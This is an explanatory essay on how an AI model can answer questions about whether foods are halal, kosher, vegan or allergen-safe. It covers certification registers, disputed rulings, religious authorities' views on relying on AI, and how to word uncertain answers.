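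News and social media are a poor substitute for the register. During the Melaka affair, one division of JAKIM named the two companies on Facebook and then deleted the post. Bernama's *JAKIM Post Removal On Halal Cert Revocation Due To Technical Error* (2026) reports that a deputy minister said such news should come only from authorised channels such as the Halal Management Division. World of Buzz's *It’s not us* (2026) reports that people online blamed a different Melaka coffee maker, which had to deny it publicly. An assistant that searched the web that week could easily have repeated the accusation.

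### Uncertified is not the same as forbidden

On 3 September 2024 JAKIM confirmed that a letter circulating online about six Malaysian restaurant chains was genuine. Newswav's *Jakim clarifies that five popular restaurant chains have no halal certifications* quotes JAKIM as saying that five of the chains "are not holders" of Malaysian halal certification. The sixth, Ayam Penyet Best, had certificates for four branches, and SAYS's *JAKIM Confirms 5 Popular F&B Chains Are Not Halal-Certified Following Viral Letter* reports that it had at least 50 outlets. Ayam Penyet Best and two of the other chains replied that their central kitchens were certified. Two more said they had not yet obtained certification but bought from halal-certified suppliers and used no alcohol.

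JAKIM's statement about certificates was accurate, but it left many Muslims who ate at these chains unsure whether they had been eating forbidden food. Later that month the Federation of Malaysian Consumers Associations complained about the confusion. Its deputy secretary-general urged JAKIM to give "clearer explanations", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Be careful when declaring halal status of firms and products*. An assistant that answers "is it halal?" with "not halal-certified" risks causing the same misunderstanding among many more people.

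Malaysia's minister for Islamic affairs explained in 2016 that restaurants seek halal certification voluntarily and that a restaurant isn't forbidden just because it lacks a certificate (Free Malaysia Today, *‘No halal cert does not mean food is haram’*). In 2024, a youth leader of the Islamist party PAS similarly wrote that Muslims could eat at the chain Bungkus Kaw Kaw if nothing clearly forbidden was present, though he strongly encouraged them to look for certified food (Focus Malaysia, *Not ‘haram’ for Muslims to dine at Bungkus Kaw Kaw*).

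MUIS's *For consumers* gives the principle that most food is halal unless the Quran or the sayings of the Prophet forbid it. It also tells Muslims to avoid doubtful food until its status becomes clear, and the Malaysian mufti's ruling described earlier requires evidence of valid slaughter for meat. So the missing certificate matters more for fried chicken than for fruit juice. If a chain's chicken comes from a certified central kitchen, the certification would be evidence of valid slaughter, but little evidence of what else the branch puts in its fryers.

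The opposite mistake is to treat an informal assurance as a certificate. A Malaysian minister told parliament in November 2024 that a "no pork, no alcohol" sign doesn't make food halal, because halal covers every ingredient and the premises (New Straits Times, *No pork no alcohol does not mean its halal*, 2024). Verify Halal reports that the religious department of Selangor, a Malaysian state, bars uncertified restaurants from displaying signs such as "No Pork, No Lard".

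Even the loss of a certificate doesn't prove that the food was forbidden. JAKIM revoked the restaurant chain Secret Recipe's certificate in 2015 over cleanliness and said it had not found forbidden ingredients (The Star, *Restaurant chain's halal certificate revoked over sanitary issues*, 2015). In 2014, JAKIM suspended Cadbury's certification over alleged pig DNA in chocolate, then reversed the decision when further tests found none. An assistant that reports a withdrawal should give the reason if the certifying body has published one.

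### When certifying bodies disagree

Some disputes are about what the rule is, so more inspection can't resolve them. One of the largest in Britain is about stunning animals (making them unconscious) before slaughter. The animal must be alive when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and scholars disagree about whether stunning is compatible with that.

The Halal Food Authority's *FAQs* permit a controlled electric stun for poultry and sheep if a vet confirms that it doesn't kill them, but prohibit the captive bolt, a device that strikes the skull. HMC rejects stunning. According to Rimi (2026), in *No clear evidence non-stun slaughter causes more welfare breaches, FSA finds*, it cites scholars who believe that stunning causes suffering and makes the animal more likely to die before the cut. A Pakistani standard on the Punjab Food Authority's website (2023) bans every form of stunning, including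 for imported meat.

The dispute affects most halal meat in Britain. Rimi cites an RSPCA figure that 88 per cent of the animals slaughtered for halal meat there in 2024 were stunned. If a user asks whether a certified chicken is halal, "yes" is correct under the Halal Food Authority's rules but wrong for someone who follows HMC. Halal Focus reports that the Halal Food Authority has since introduced a separate "Traditional Halal" mark for stun-free meat, so the user may now be able to find the answer on the packet.

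Kosher agencies disagree about whether gelatine from pigs can be kosher. OU Kosher and Star-K told the Vegetarian Resource Group in 2021 that it never is. But Yacoubou (2021), in *Kosher Gelatin Update for Vegetarians and Vegans [2021]*, also interviewed two rabbis who certify it. Rabbi Amiel Novoseller of Ko Kosher Service argues that acid treatment makes the bones and hides unfit even for a dog, so they are no longer food and can't be non-kosher. Rabbi Sheldon Goldsmith argues that the chemistry produces a new substance, which is pareve whatever animal it came from.

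OU Kosher's *Gelatin from Non-Kosher Animals* follows two leading American rabbis, Moshe Feinstein (who also issued the sauerkraut ruling) and Aharon Kotler, who ruled against gelatine from non-kosher animals. Kotler reasoned that making gelatine turns the bones back into food, so the biblical ban may still apply. OU Kosher adds that the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, lists pigskin among the things the Bible forbids. That weakens the case for permitting gelatine from pig hides in particular.

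Gelatine from cattle that were not slaughtered by the kosher method has far more defenders. Kosher Supervisory Services' *How the Poskim Have Ruled* lists more than forty authorities who permitted it or seem to have, and reports that Israel's Chief Rabbinate certified it for decades. The compiler's grandfather certified a gelatine dessert, so the list is not from a neutral party, but it shows that the lenient view isn't fringe.

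Novoseller wouldn't tell Yacoubou which products with pig gelatine he certifies, but he said that at least four or five other certifiers accept it. Marshmallows labelled "kosher" may therefore contain pig gelatine. An assistant should name the certifier without judging which rabbis are right. If the user follows OU Kosher or Star-K, it should also tell them that those agencies would reject pig gelatine no matter who had certified it.

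Some certifying bodies publish lists of the foreign bodies they recognise, which an assistant can use to answer questions about a mark from abroad. In 2022 JAKIM recognised six bodies in China and 84 in 46 other countries, according to Bernama's *Poser over Halal Status Of Imported Products Sold on E-Commerce Sites* (2022). A wholesaler told Bernama that an Islamic authority in Yunnan had certified his imported snacks, but Bernama couldn't find that authority on JAKIM's list. An assistant asked about the snacks should say that they have a certificate from a body JAKIM doesn't recognise, but might still be halal.

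### Marks that nobody authorised

On 28 September 2026, Star-K warned that large cans of fruit cocktail from China bore its symbol without permission. The cherries were coloured with carmine, which isn't kosher and was listed in the ingredients. An assistant that relied on the symbol alone would have wrongly said the product was kosher.

Star-K's *Alerts* (2026) include six other notices that year about food or capsules with an unauthorised symbol. A jar of roasted aubergine carried both Star-K's symbol and the Passover certification of another agency, which told Star-K that it knew nothing about the production. Invented symbols may be harder to catch. JNS's *Kashrut website warns about fake kosher symbols in India* describes companies that sell "certification" with no recognised rabbi behind it. Rabbi Sholom Tendler, a Star-K inspector, told JNS that such certification is more common than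 stolen marks and advised shoppers to call the agency behind any symbol that looks wrong.

A missing mark can mislead too. KLBD notes that some companies leave its logo off certified products. In July 2026, K-COR reported that Aldi fruit strips carried Star-K's symbol on some packages and no kosher mark on others, and it told shoppers to check each package. So a mark in a photograph is strong evidence but not proof, and an assistant should check it against the register and the ingredients.

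### Vegans and people with allergies

Vegans have trademark schemes instead of religious certifying bodies. Under The Vegan Society's *The Vegan Trademark Standards*, experts assess a product's ingredients, manufacturing methods and precautions against contamination. The licence lasts 12 or 24 months, and the maker must get new approval before changing an ingredient, supplier or process. The standards mention site audits mainly for restaurants and caterers, so the check on a packet of biscuits probably relies mostly on documents.

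If a product has no trademark, the assistant should send the user to its maker. Novoseller told Yacoubou that the processing aids left off a label sometimes include gelatine. If the product is kosher, the agency that certified it may also know whether the maker used gelatine.

None of these bodies can assure someone with an allergy that a food is safe. The Vegan Society allows up to 100 parts per million of animal contamination, or 3 milligrams in a 30-gram serving, and states that its trademark isn't an allergen certification. Laboratory tests described in safefood's *Vegan food labelling* found egg or dairy in 24 of 61 products labelled vegan. A kosher mark can also be wrong about milk. In autumn 2025, Eidlitz relayed an alert about a hazelnut sandwich certified as dairy but mistakenly labelled pareve.

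A person with an allergy should start with the label on the packet in their hand. An assistant can also search for recalls and allergy alerts, which the label can't show. *Sesame Allergy Alert* (2026), from the American allergy charity FARE, passed on a government warning about raw beef and pork that might contain undeclared sesame. The government didn't request a recall because shops no longer had the meat, but some of it could still have been in people's freezers. If the label doesn't make clear whether the food was made on shared equipment, the user can ask the maker. In a restaurant, the user needs to ask the kitchen about the specific dish that day, because an online menu won't show that the cook has switched sauces.

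### Should an assistant always refer?

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by having the assistant refer every status question to a certifying body. A referral can't wrongly assure the user that a product is suitable, and it sends them to people with better evidence. In Melaka, even an assistant that read the packet correctly would have missed the brushes. A certifying body can also order a recall when it finds a mistake, while an assistant usually can't reach the people it has already told yes.

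But the rule would make the assistant withhold answers it knows. A user doesn't need to ask JAKIM whether a pork sausage is halal. The rule would also send people to bodies that can't help them. OU Kosher can confirm that it doesn't certify a biscuit, but if it has never inspected the biscuit, it doesn't know where the emulsifier came from. And someone who asks whether they may eat fish and milk together is asking about Jewish dietary law, so a certifying body's product list won't help, and a rabbi may be the right person to ask.

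Always referring users to a certifier would also favour companies that can afford certification. OU Kosher charges a processing fee and travel costs before the first inspection. MUIS requires two or three Muslim employees at each premises, which may be easy for a chain but impossible for a one-person stall. MUIS doesn't penalise Muslim owners who call their own food halal without a certificate, because it regards that as their religious responsibility. A researcher for ISEAS (2016), a Singapore research institute, found that many Muslims in the Malaysian suburb of Bangi happily ate at Muslim-owned cafés that JAKIM had not certified. If an assistant answered every question about such a café with "ask JAKIM", it would steer customers towards chains without any evidence against the café.

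An assistant should refer the user when the answer depends on a fact that it can't find but someone else can, and it should send them to whoever has that fact. Certification costs money because it involves inspection, and users who want inspected food are entitled to insist on it. The assistant should therefore ask users what they accept rather than impose the stricter standard on all of them.

### The procedure, applied to the biscuits

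1. Establish the user's observance or allergy and, if it would change the answer, which certifying bodies they accept.
2. Read the ingredients and warnings. If one of them rules the food out, say no and explain why.
3. For an observance, search the relevant registers and alerts for the exact product in the user's country. If an entry matches and nothing contradicts it, say yes and report the details of the entry. For an allergy, check recalls and the maker's information instead.
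4. If the packet has a mark but the register has no matching entry, send the user to the body that owns the mark.
5. If there is no certificate, don't call the food forbidden for that reason. Name the missing fact and the person who can supply it.
6. If nobody can answer in time, follow the default that the user's tradition or allergy requires.

The biscuits from the first section contain vegetable shortening, E471 and natural flavouring. The packet has a "may contain milk" warning and no certification mark. For the person with a milk allergy, the answer is no, and the procedure ends at step 2.

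The Muslim user can't tell from the ingredient list whether the biscuits are halal. The assistant still searches the halal registers, since a certified product may lack a logo. If it finds no entry, it tells the user that the biscuits are doubtful and suggests three questions for the maker: what the E471 is made from, what the flavouring contains and which solvent it uses, and whether anything made from pigs, including cleaning brushes, touches the production line. Satisfactory answers may be enough for a Muslim who accepts a manufacturer's word, but not for one who eats only certified food.

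The vegan can check whether the biscuits carry The Vegan Society's trademark and, if they don't, ask the maker the first two questions. The answers would probably be enough, unless the vegan also objects to traces of milk.

The maker of uncertified biscuits can't settle whether they are kosher for an observant Jew, even by proving that every ingredient came from plants, because no kosher supervisor has checked the ovens. If the user called OU Kosher, it would probably only reply that it doesn't certify the biscuits. The assistant should explain this and suggest a certified packet from the same shelf.

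## What do religious authorities say about relying on an AI's answer?

A certifying body's register can show whether a packet of biscuits is certified, but not what religious law requires of a particular person. Believers have traditionally asked a rabbi or an Islamic scholar about that, and some now ask an AI assistant first. Most of the authorities who have commented accept using AI to look up what is in the law books, but they object when someone acts on its answer as though a scholar had ruled on their case.

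### Reporting the law and ruling on a case

Someone who asks "I stirred tonight's chicken soup with a dairy spoon, so can I serve it?" wants a ruling, rather than general information about what Jewish law says about a dairy spoon in a meat pot. Before ruling, a rabbi would usually want to know whether the soup was hot, when the spoon last touched hot dairy food and how much soup there is. He might also ask whether guests are about to arrive, because Jewish law allows some leniencies in pressing circumstances.

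In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Raskin, a community rabbi in the Israeli city of Petach Tikvah, accepts that AI can help collect information but doubts that it can judge the questioner's circumstances and level of observance. He says that before ruling, a rabbi must know the legal sources, the details of the question, and how the law applies to this person in this situation. Rabbis often give different people conflicting rulings on the same question, and they have long been reluctant to answer some questions from strangers by phone or text.

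Jewish law distinguished between issuing a ruling and repeating one long before computers. The Talmud forbids a student to issue a ruling in front of his teacher. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* (a posek is an authority who issues rulings) recounts that in the thirteenth century Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg exempted a student who repeats a ruling from a book, because the student is only passing on what he has learned. By the same reasoning, a computer may tell people what a standard code says about a case.

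The article argues that a new ruling is a different kind of act. Under another Talmudic rule, once one rabbi has forbidden something in a specific case, a second rabbi may not permit it. One explanation is that the first ruling gave the food a religious status. A rabbi who rules on a doubtful chicken makes it kosher or non-kosher for the person who asked. The article treats ruling as a religious duty that only people bound by the commandments can perform, so an AI could not perform it even if it knew the sources perfectly. Its author presents this only as a suggestion, and knows of no text that bars even a learned non-Jew from ruling.

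A user who dislikes a rabbi's answer may then ask an assistant. If the rabbi has forbidden a soup, for example, the assistant can explain the likely reason and help the user bring him any facts he was missing. It shouldn't tell the user to serve the soup on the basis of a more lenient opinion it has found.

### What Muslim authorities have decided

The most detailed Muslim ruling comes from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state institution that issues fatwas. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, it told a questioner who often asked AI applications for religious rulings that it is not permissible to rely on them for a fatwa. Grand Mufti Nazir ‘Ayyad issued the ruling on 22 September 2025, according to the Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*.

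Under the ruling, AI is lawful in itself, and the status of its use depends on its purpose. But someone who issues a fatwa conveys God's law, so he must be a Muslim who is legally accountable for his actions, trustworthy, upright and capable of deriving rulings. AI applications, according to the ruling, give answers that may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and they follow no sound method for deriving law from its sources. Rulings based on custom also have to change when the custom does, which requires knowledge of the time, the place and the people involved.

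These reasons apply to some food questions more than others. For example, changes in custom don't affect whether Muslims may eat pork. Better software might resolve the complaint about accuracy, and the ruling refers only to "current applications". But a more accurate program still wouldn't be a Muslim who is accountable for what it tells people.

Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that, in a separate ruling, Dar al-Ifta forbade relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, because a program may attribute a false meaning to the text. It directed Muslims to recognised commentaries and qualified scholars instead. The two rulings cover different requests. A user who asks "May I eat crab?" is seeking a fatwa, while one who asks "What does the Quran's verse about food from the sea mean?" is seeking an interpretation.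 An assistant can answer the second question by reporting a named commentary's explanation, without offering its own reading.

Neither ruling forbids asking AI about religion. ‘Ayyad, in *Resolving Family Issues*, encourages people to use it to find authentic sources, explore scholarly opinions and prepare questions for a scholar. He mainly worries that someone might end a marriage because of an AI's answer, but one of the errors he describes could easily occur with food. An AI may overlook a difference between schools of law, or combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse.

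Scholars at Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large Muslim organisation in Indonesia, similarly decided that Muslims may ask AI about religion but may not adopt its answers as guidance to act on. ANTARA's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis* dates the decision to September 2023. The committee's chairman told ANTARA that nobody could yet guarantee the answers were true. He also worried about bias, because non-Muslims were developing the systems. The organisation recommended building its own system with content from people qualified to give fatwas.

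The line between asking an AI and acting on its answer is hard to keep in a shop, because someone who asks about a packet of sweets will probably buy it or put it back within a minute. An assistant can help by naming the scholar or institution whose view it reports. The user then has a human authority to follow and can check that the authority really holds that view.

In April 2026, the website of Jordan's Iftaa Department published *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article by one of the department's researchers (Al-Sharif, 2026). The article, which is not itself a fatwa, explains that a fatwa applies the law to a specific reality, including the questioner's circumstances and the likely consequences. Al-Sharif writes that a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue fatwas, may use AI to gather opinions, index evidence and search past rulings. But he must review its output,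 take full responsibility for the fatwa and tell the questioner that AI was only a tool.

Al-Sharif also warns that people may confuse a fatwa with general education. An assistant can cause this confusion without using the word "fatwa". *Chat GPMufti*, from the American think tank CSIS, reported that ChatGPT declined to issue fatwas. Such a refusal does little to prevent the confusion if the assistant then answers "may I eat this?" with an unqualified "yes, you may".

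In a reply to parliament, MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), Singapore's government acknowledged that generative AI offers easy access but warned of the risks of using it as the primary source of religious guidance. Complex matters may need context and interpretation from religious teachers. MUIS has tailored a language model with selected data to help its scholars research fatwas, and the scholars oversee the final rulings. They can check the model's work against their own training, which a member of the public usually can't do.

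The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, has addressed AI only in general terms. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default, subject to six conditions, including a lawful purpose, honesty and transparency. The resolution doesn't mention fatwas, so an assistant shouldn't cite it as permission to issue them.

Malaysia's JAKIM plans to use AI for a more limited job. Its director-general said in May 2026 that a new system, MyeHALAL 2.0, would compare each application for halal certification with JAKIM's ingredient database (Bernama, *JAKIM To Use AI To Speed Up Halal Certification Process*, 2026). He expected to introduce it within a few months and hoped it would shorten processing times. Under this plan, officials have already classified the ingredients, and the software applies their classifications to a company's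 documents. An assistant that reads a label for a shopper usually has neither JAKIM's database nor the company's documents.

### Would a more accurate AI be enough?

Rabbis who use AI often complain about invented sources. Rabbi Yitzi Genack of Pittsburgh told Jewish Action, for its article *When Rabbis Meet AI*, that he had asked for a source sheet for a class and received a paragraph attributed to Moshe Feinstein's collected rulings, with an exact citation. When he checked the book, the paragraph wasn't there. A fake ruling attributed to such a respected authority could easily persuade someone who doesn't own the book.

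Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads a yeshiva in Israel, has had the same trouble but still uses AI almost daily. Amar (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, reports that Harel divides a rabbi's work into four tasks. He finds AI useful for providing information, as long as someone checks the sources in the books. He would not let it decide between authorities who disagree. For applying the law to complex cases and for developing new rulings, he accepts it only as a starting point. For one question that the Shulchan Aruch doesn't explicitly discuss, AI suggested a useful direction, which he followed up in the rabbinic literature and with another rabbi.

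Invented sources may become rarer. NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (November 2026) describes HalachaBench, a project that gives language models the ordination exams of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The models had no web access, and the questions appeared after the models were trained. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost 80 out of 100, which the project's creators consider excellent even for a person, while Grok scored about 22. The models did well on prayer and tithes and worst on marital intimacy and family purity. The article gives no separate score for kosher food. Other AI models graded the exams.

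A high exam score answers only part of Harel's objection. He told his students, "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven." When people bring him a question, he is afraid of leading them astray, and he regards that fear as part of ruling. Raskin adds that the Torah tells Jews to take their questions to the judges of their own time, and that God helps an upright rabbi to rule correctly. Jewish Vues is less sure about the argument from divine help, and asks why that help couldn't come through an AI if God gives it for the questioner's sake.

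Whether a program with a rabbi's expertise would be just as acceptable to follow is a question within Jewish law. Someone could argue that it would be, because rabbis today don't hold the formal authority of the ancient high court and people follow them for their expertise. Testing can show whether a program has that expertise but not whether expertise is enough, and an assistant shouldn't settle that question in its own favour.

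Some communities reject AI altogether. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) reports that the Skver Hasidim banned its use after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and called it a "window into heresy". Harel, by contrast, wants people to keep using AI and know its limits.

### Could an AI be a kosher inspector?

A kosher inspector, or mashgiach, mainly establishes facts, such as which cheese a kitchen used. He often visits only from time to time, and the system works because staff fear he could arrive at any moment. Many factories and restaurants also have cameras, and Jewish Vues' *Can AI Be a Mashgiach?* considers whether an AI could monitor them.

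Under Jewish law, the answer depends on whether an inspector who reports that everything was in order is acting as a witness to the food's kosher status. If he is, he must be an observant adult Jew, which excludes AI. But an inspector who comes and goes doesn't see most of the production, so he may only be reporting what he found to the supervising rabbi, who vouches for the food. In that case, an AI could supply some of the reports.

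The article then discusses two rulings by Feinstein in the Yoreh De'ah section of his collected responsa. In 2:44, he permits a woman to work as a kosher inspector. He accepts her testimony in complex kosher matters but doesn't accept a woman in a position of communal authority, so a rabbi formally issues the certificate. That arrangement resembles an AI working under a rabbi, but it doesn't support the case for AI, because the woman still testifies to the rabbi about the food.

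The preceding responsum, 2:43, offers a more promising basis for relying on an AI. In it, Feinstein writes that in many practical kosher matters people rely on someone's established trustworthiness, without formal testimony. Jewish Vues suggests that this might extend to an AI after thorough testing, since it has no personal interest in the outcome and doesn't get distracted. The article limits the suggestion to monitoring video. A human inspector would still visit the site, because cameras miss things and people can tamper with them.

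Feinstein was writing about people known to be honest, but Jewish Vues extends his reasoning to software. Someone could object that an honest person refuses to lie even when lying would benefit them, while a tested program has only a record of accuracy. Kosher supervision already relies on machines for some tasks, though. Price, the OU Kosher rabbi quoted earlier, describes plants where robots check over a million eggs a day, more than any inspector could, and remove those with blood spots, which Jewish law forbids.

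OU Kosher still requires inspectors in restaurants. Its late senior adviser, Rabbi Yisroel Belsky, rejected video monitoring as a substitute for an on-site inspector for cheese. Price writes in Jewish Action that a gifted inspector can sense that something is wrong, perhaps because a machine operator avoids eye contact, and then look more closely.

At headquarters, OU Kosher wants to use AI to search decades of inspection reports. Before the agency certifies a new plant, the system could find past problems at similar plants and list the stages of production that need special attention. It could also plan visits for the agency's nearly 1,000 inspectors and improve the public product search, so that a search for "dairy-free" finds soy milk even if those words aren't in the product's name. According to Price, senior staff must review and validate any AI suggestion before the agency acts on it.

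A shopper's assistant doesn't work under such conditions, since nobody has validated it as a kosher inspector, it can't visit the factory, and no rabbi reviews its reply. So even if trustworthiness is enough, an assistant that judges biscuits from a photograph hasn't been shown to be trustworthy. If it instead reports an entry in OU Kosher's register, the user relies on OU Kosher's inspection and only needs the assistant to read the entry correctly.

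### Shellfish and the schools of Sunni law

A plain yes or no to the question "Is shellfish halal?" would be wrong for some Muslims because schools of Islamic law disagree. The Hanafi school permits only fish among sea animals, so it forbids lobster and mussels. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools generally permit food from the sea.

An assistant could reply, "The Hanafi school doesn't allow lobster or mussels, but the other three Sunni schools do. Do you follow one of them, and which shellfish is it?" This reports the law without choosing between the schools. If the user answers "Maliki, and it's mussels", the assistant can say that the Maliki school permits mussels, but that this covers only the animal and the sauce may contain wine.

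The type of shellfish matters because rulings also vary within schools. Hanafi scholars disagree about prawns because only some count them as fish. Classical Shafi'i texts list crab among the forbidden animals that live both on land and in water, though some present-day authorities in mainly Shafi'i countries permit it. An assistant that has learned only "Hanafi no, everyone else yes" would get some of these cases wrong. It may also be more accurate on some schools than others. In Atif and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did better on Hanafi law than on Maliki.

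Some Muslims don't know which school they follow, or don't follow a single one. The assistant could ask these users whose guidance they usually accept, such as a local mosque or a national fatwa office. The user's country is only a clue. Turkey is mainly Hanafi and Indonesia mainly Shafi'i, but a user in London could belong to any school.

Suppose a Hanafi user is at dinner with Maliki in-laws who have cooked mussels, and asks whether they may follow the in-laws' school this once to avoid offending them. The assistant can report both schools' rulings on mussels, but the user is asking whether their situation justifies departing from their own school. Scholars disagree about when a person may do that, and the answer may depend on the family and the user's reasons. The assistant can explain the disagreement and help the user put the question to a scholar. It shouldn't say "go ahead, God will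 understand" or "you must refuse", because either would be a ruling.

Kadous and colleagues built a similar limit into their test of advice to religious users. They leave the decision to the person's own rabbi when Jewish authorities genuinely disagree. Deferring to a rabbi is appropriate for such disputes, but not for settled rules such as the ban on pork.

### People with no scholar to ask

Many people can't easily ask a scholar. A convert in a small town may not know an imam, and a student may be too embarrassed to ask a rabbi about a mistake in the kitchen. Others need an answer at midnight or in a language that no local scholar speaks. If an assistant only tells them to ask a scholar, they may guess or take a stranger's advice on a forum, and either could be worse than a careful answer from the assistant.

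Consulting a distant scholar is easier than it used to be. Dar al-Ifta publishes a telephone number and an email address, and Jordan's Iftaa Department takes questions through its website. An assistant can give the user these contacts and help write the question, including facts the scholar would otherwise have to ask for. But a remote scholar may still decline to rule for a stranger, as Raskin notes, and a reply may take longer than the user can wait.

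Official AI services could fill some of the gap, but they may not last. According to CSIS, the United Arab Emirates ended its Virtual Ifta programme within two years as the government shifted its focus to business uses of AI.

Published rulings are often the best help available at short notice. An assistant can find a fatwa or responsum on the same question and tell the user who issued it, when, and for what circumstances, so that the judgment still comes from the scholar. Because AI has often invented citations, the assistant should open the ruling and link to it. It should also point out any difference between the published case and the user's, for example if the ruling covers accidental contact and the user's contact was deliberate.

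When there is no published ruling and nobody to ask, the assistant can still explain how the user's school treats the facts as described, say that this isn't a ruling, and remind the user what their tradition advises when in doubt. The user can usually put off eating the food until they can ask, so a Hanafi who is unsure about prawns can eat rice tonight and ask a scholar tomorrow.

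## How should an uncertain answer be worded?

A user in a shop may ask about a packet of biscuits when the assistant can't find the fact that decides the answer. The assistant could reply "probably fine" or "I can't tell, because the label doesn't give the source of the emulsifier." Both replies can come from the same knowledge, but the first will usually lead the user to buy the biscuits, while the second gives them something to find out.

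### What developers have published

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, attributes the latest revision to the need for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. A user can therefore have a short answer or a chatty one, but that preference shouldn't change what the answer says about whether a food is halal.

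The October 2025 version had a more detailed section on doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, despite many wording changes. In the older text, OpenAI (2025) gave the rule of thumb that a model should mention its uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does. The more uncertain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more explicit it should be. Doubt about E471 easily meets this test for a Muslim, who might put the packet back, but is irrelevant to someone avoiding only milk.

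OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for food, but it doesn't settle when an assistant should guess, because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose a hedged right answer causes the user 0.5 units of trouble, no answer causes 1 and a hedged wrong answer causes 2. If p is the chance that the guess is right, a hedged guess causes less trouble on average than no answer when 0.5p + 2(1 − p) is less than 1, or when p is above about 67 per cent. If a hedged wrong answer causes 50 units instead, which also fits the ranking, the guess has to be about 99 per cent likely to be right.

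An assistant can often avoid this choice by answering a slightly different question. It can state confidently that "The label doesn't show whether these are halal", because that is true whether the emulsifier came from palm oil or lard. This answer also gives the user more information than "I don't know".

The 2025 text is less helpful for questions asked from inside a religion. Under it, models were to answer factual questions using the best evidence, and generally to answer moral questions by presenting laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. A Hanafi's question "May I eat mussels?" doesn't fit neatly into either category. A survey of all the schools would make the answer hard to find, while a flat "no" would present one school's rule as everybody's. An assistant can say "The Hanafi school doesn't permit mussels", which is a factual statement about the rule this user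 follows and doesn't endorse it.

Deferring to the user's autonomy can also be a mistake when the user has a duty to keep. In one of the 2025 examples, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you". Kadous and colleagues counted nearly the same words as a failure when a model used them about missing Friday prayer. The reply suits a choice that belongs entirely to the user, but someone who keeps kosher has already made the relevant choice and is asking what it requires.

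Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character helps with honesty, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. An honest friend who had never heard of E471 might see "vegetable shortening" and call the biscuits halal. A developer that relies on character still has to teach the model which facts determine a food's status.

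AI models may also fall short of the behaviour their published rules aim for. Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### What different kinds of hedge convey

An assistant can express doubt with a phrase about itself (such as "I'm not sure"), a percentage, a general disclaimer or a statement of what information is missing. Comparing these wordings is enough to show that they differ in how much information they can give the user, but finding out how shoppers interpret them requires testing with shoppers.

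People may read more into a statement about food than its words literally mean, as happened with JAKIM's statement about uncertified restaurant chains. So an uncertain answer has to be worded to guard against misreading as well as to be technically true.

The phrases "I think" and "I'm not sure", which OpenAI recommended in 2025 for ordinary conversation, are natural but describe only the assistant's state of mind. A user who reads "I'm not sure these are halal" can't tell whether the assistant didn't search, searched and found nothing, or found two conflicting sources, each of which calls for a different next step.

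The same guidance suggested naming the cause of the doubt where it might matter, as in "if my information is up to date". That is much more useful for food. The causes it listed include gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, ambiguity about what the user wants, and facts that nobody can supply, such as private information. For a packet of food, the assistant can be more specific still:

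| Cause of the doubt | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The label omits the fact | "The label doesn't give the source of the E471." |
| The record may be out of date | "This list is from March, and the recipe may have changed since." |
| The photo is unclear | "I can't read the last line of the ingredients. Could you take another photo?" |
| The assistant hasn't checked | "I can't open the register from here, so search it for the exact product name." |
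| The user's rule is unknown | "Do you avoid milk because of an allergy?" |

Disagreement between authorities doesn't belong in this table, because each authority's ruling is known. Writing "mussels may be halal" would suggest that the rulings are unclear, when one clearly permits mussels and another clearly forbids them.

Whether assistants should give percentages is harder to judge. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid them unless asked. One argument for giving them when answering status questions is that an exact figure would let users apply their own standard. Someone who needs 99 per cent certainty could refuse a biscuit that someone else would accept at 90.

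An estimate such as "92 per cent likely to be halal" is only as reliable as the model's calibration. The model might base it on a guess about how many bakeries buy plant-based emulsifiers, but the user could easily think it describes the bakery they asked about. An assistant can give a number to a user who asks for one, as long as it explains what the number is based on and still says which fact is missing.

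A general disclaimer is weakest of all because it doesn't vary with the answer. ChatGPT already shows users a notice to check important facts, and OpenAI describes this notice as independent of the model's responses. Suppose a user believes nine in ten biscuits like these are halal. A warning that appears under every reply doesn't change that estimate, since it would have appeared whatever the packet contained. Users who see it every day also have little reason to keep reading it.

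### Why "probably halal" and "always check the label" fail

"Probably" covers a wide range. One person might use it when 60 per cent sure and another when 95 per cent sure. Neither is enough for a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, yet "probably halal" sounds like permission. For a user who needs to be 90 per cent sure, 95 is enough and 60 is not, but the user can't tell which is meant.

The phrase also fails a Muslim who avoids doubtful matters, because it presents a mushbooh product as a halal one with a small reservation.

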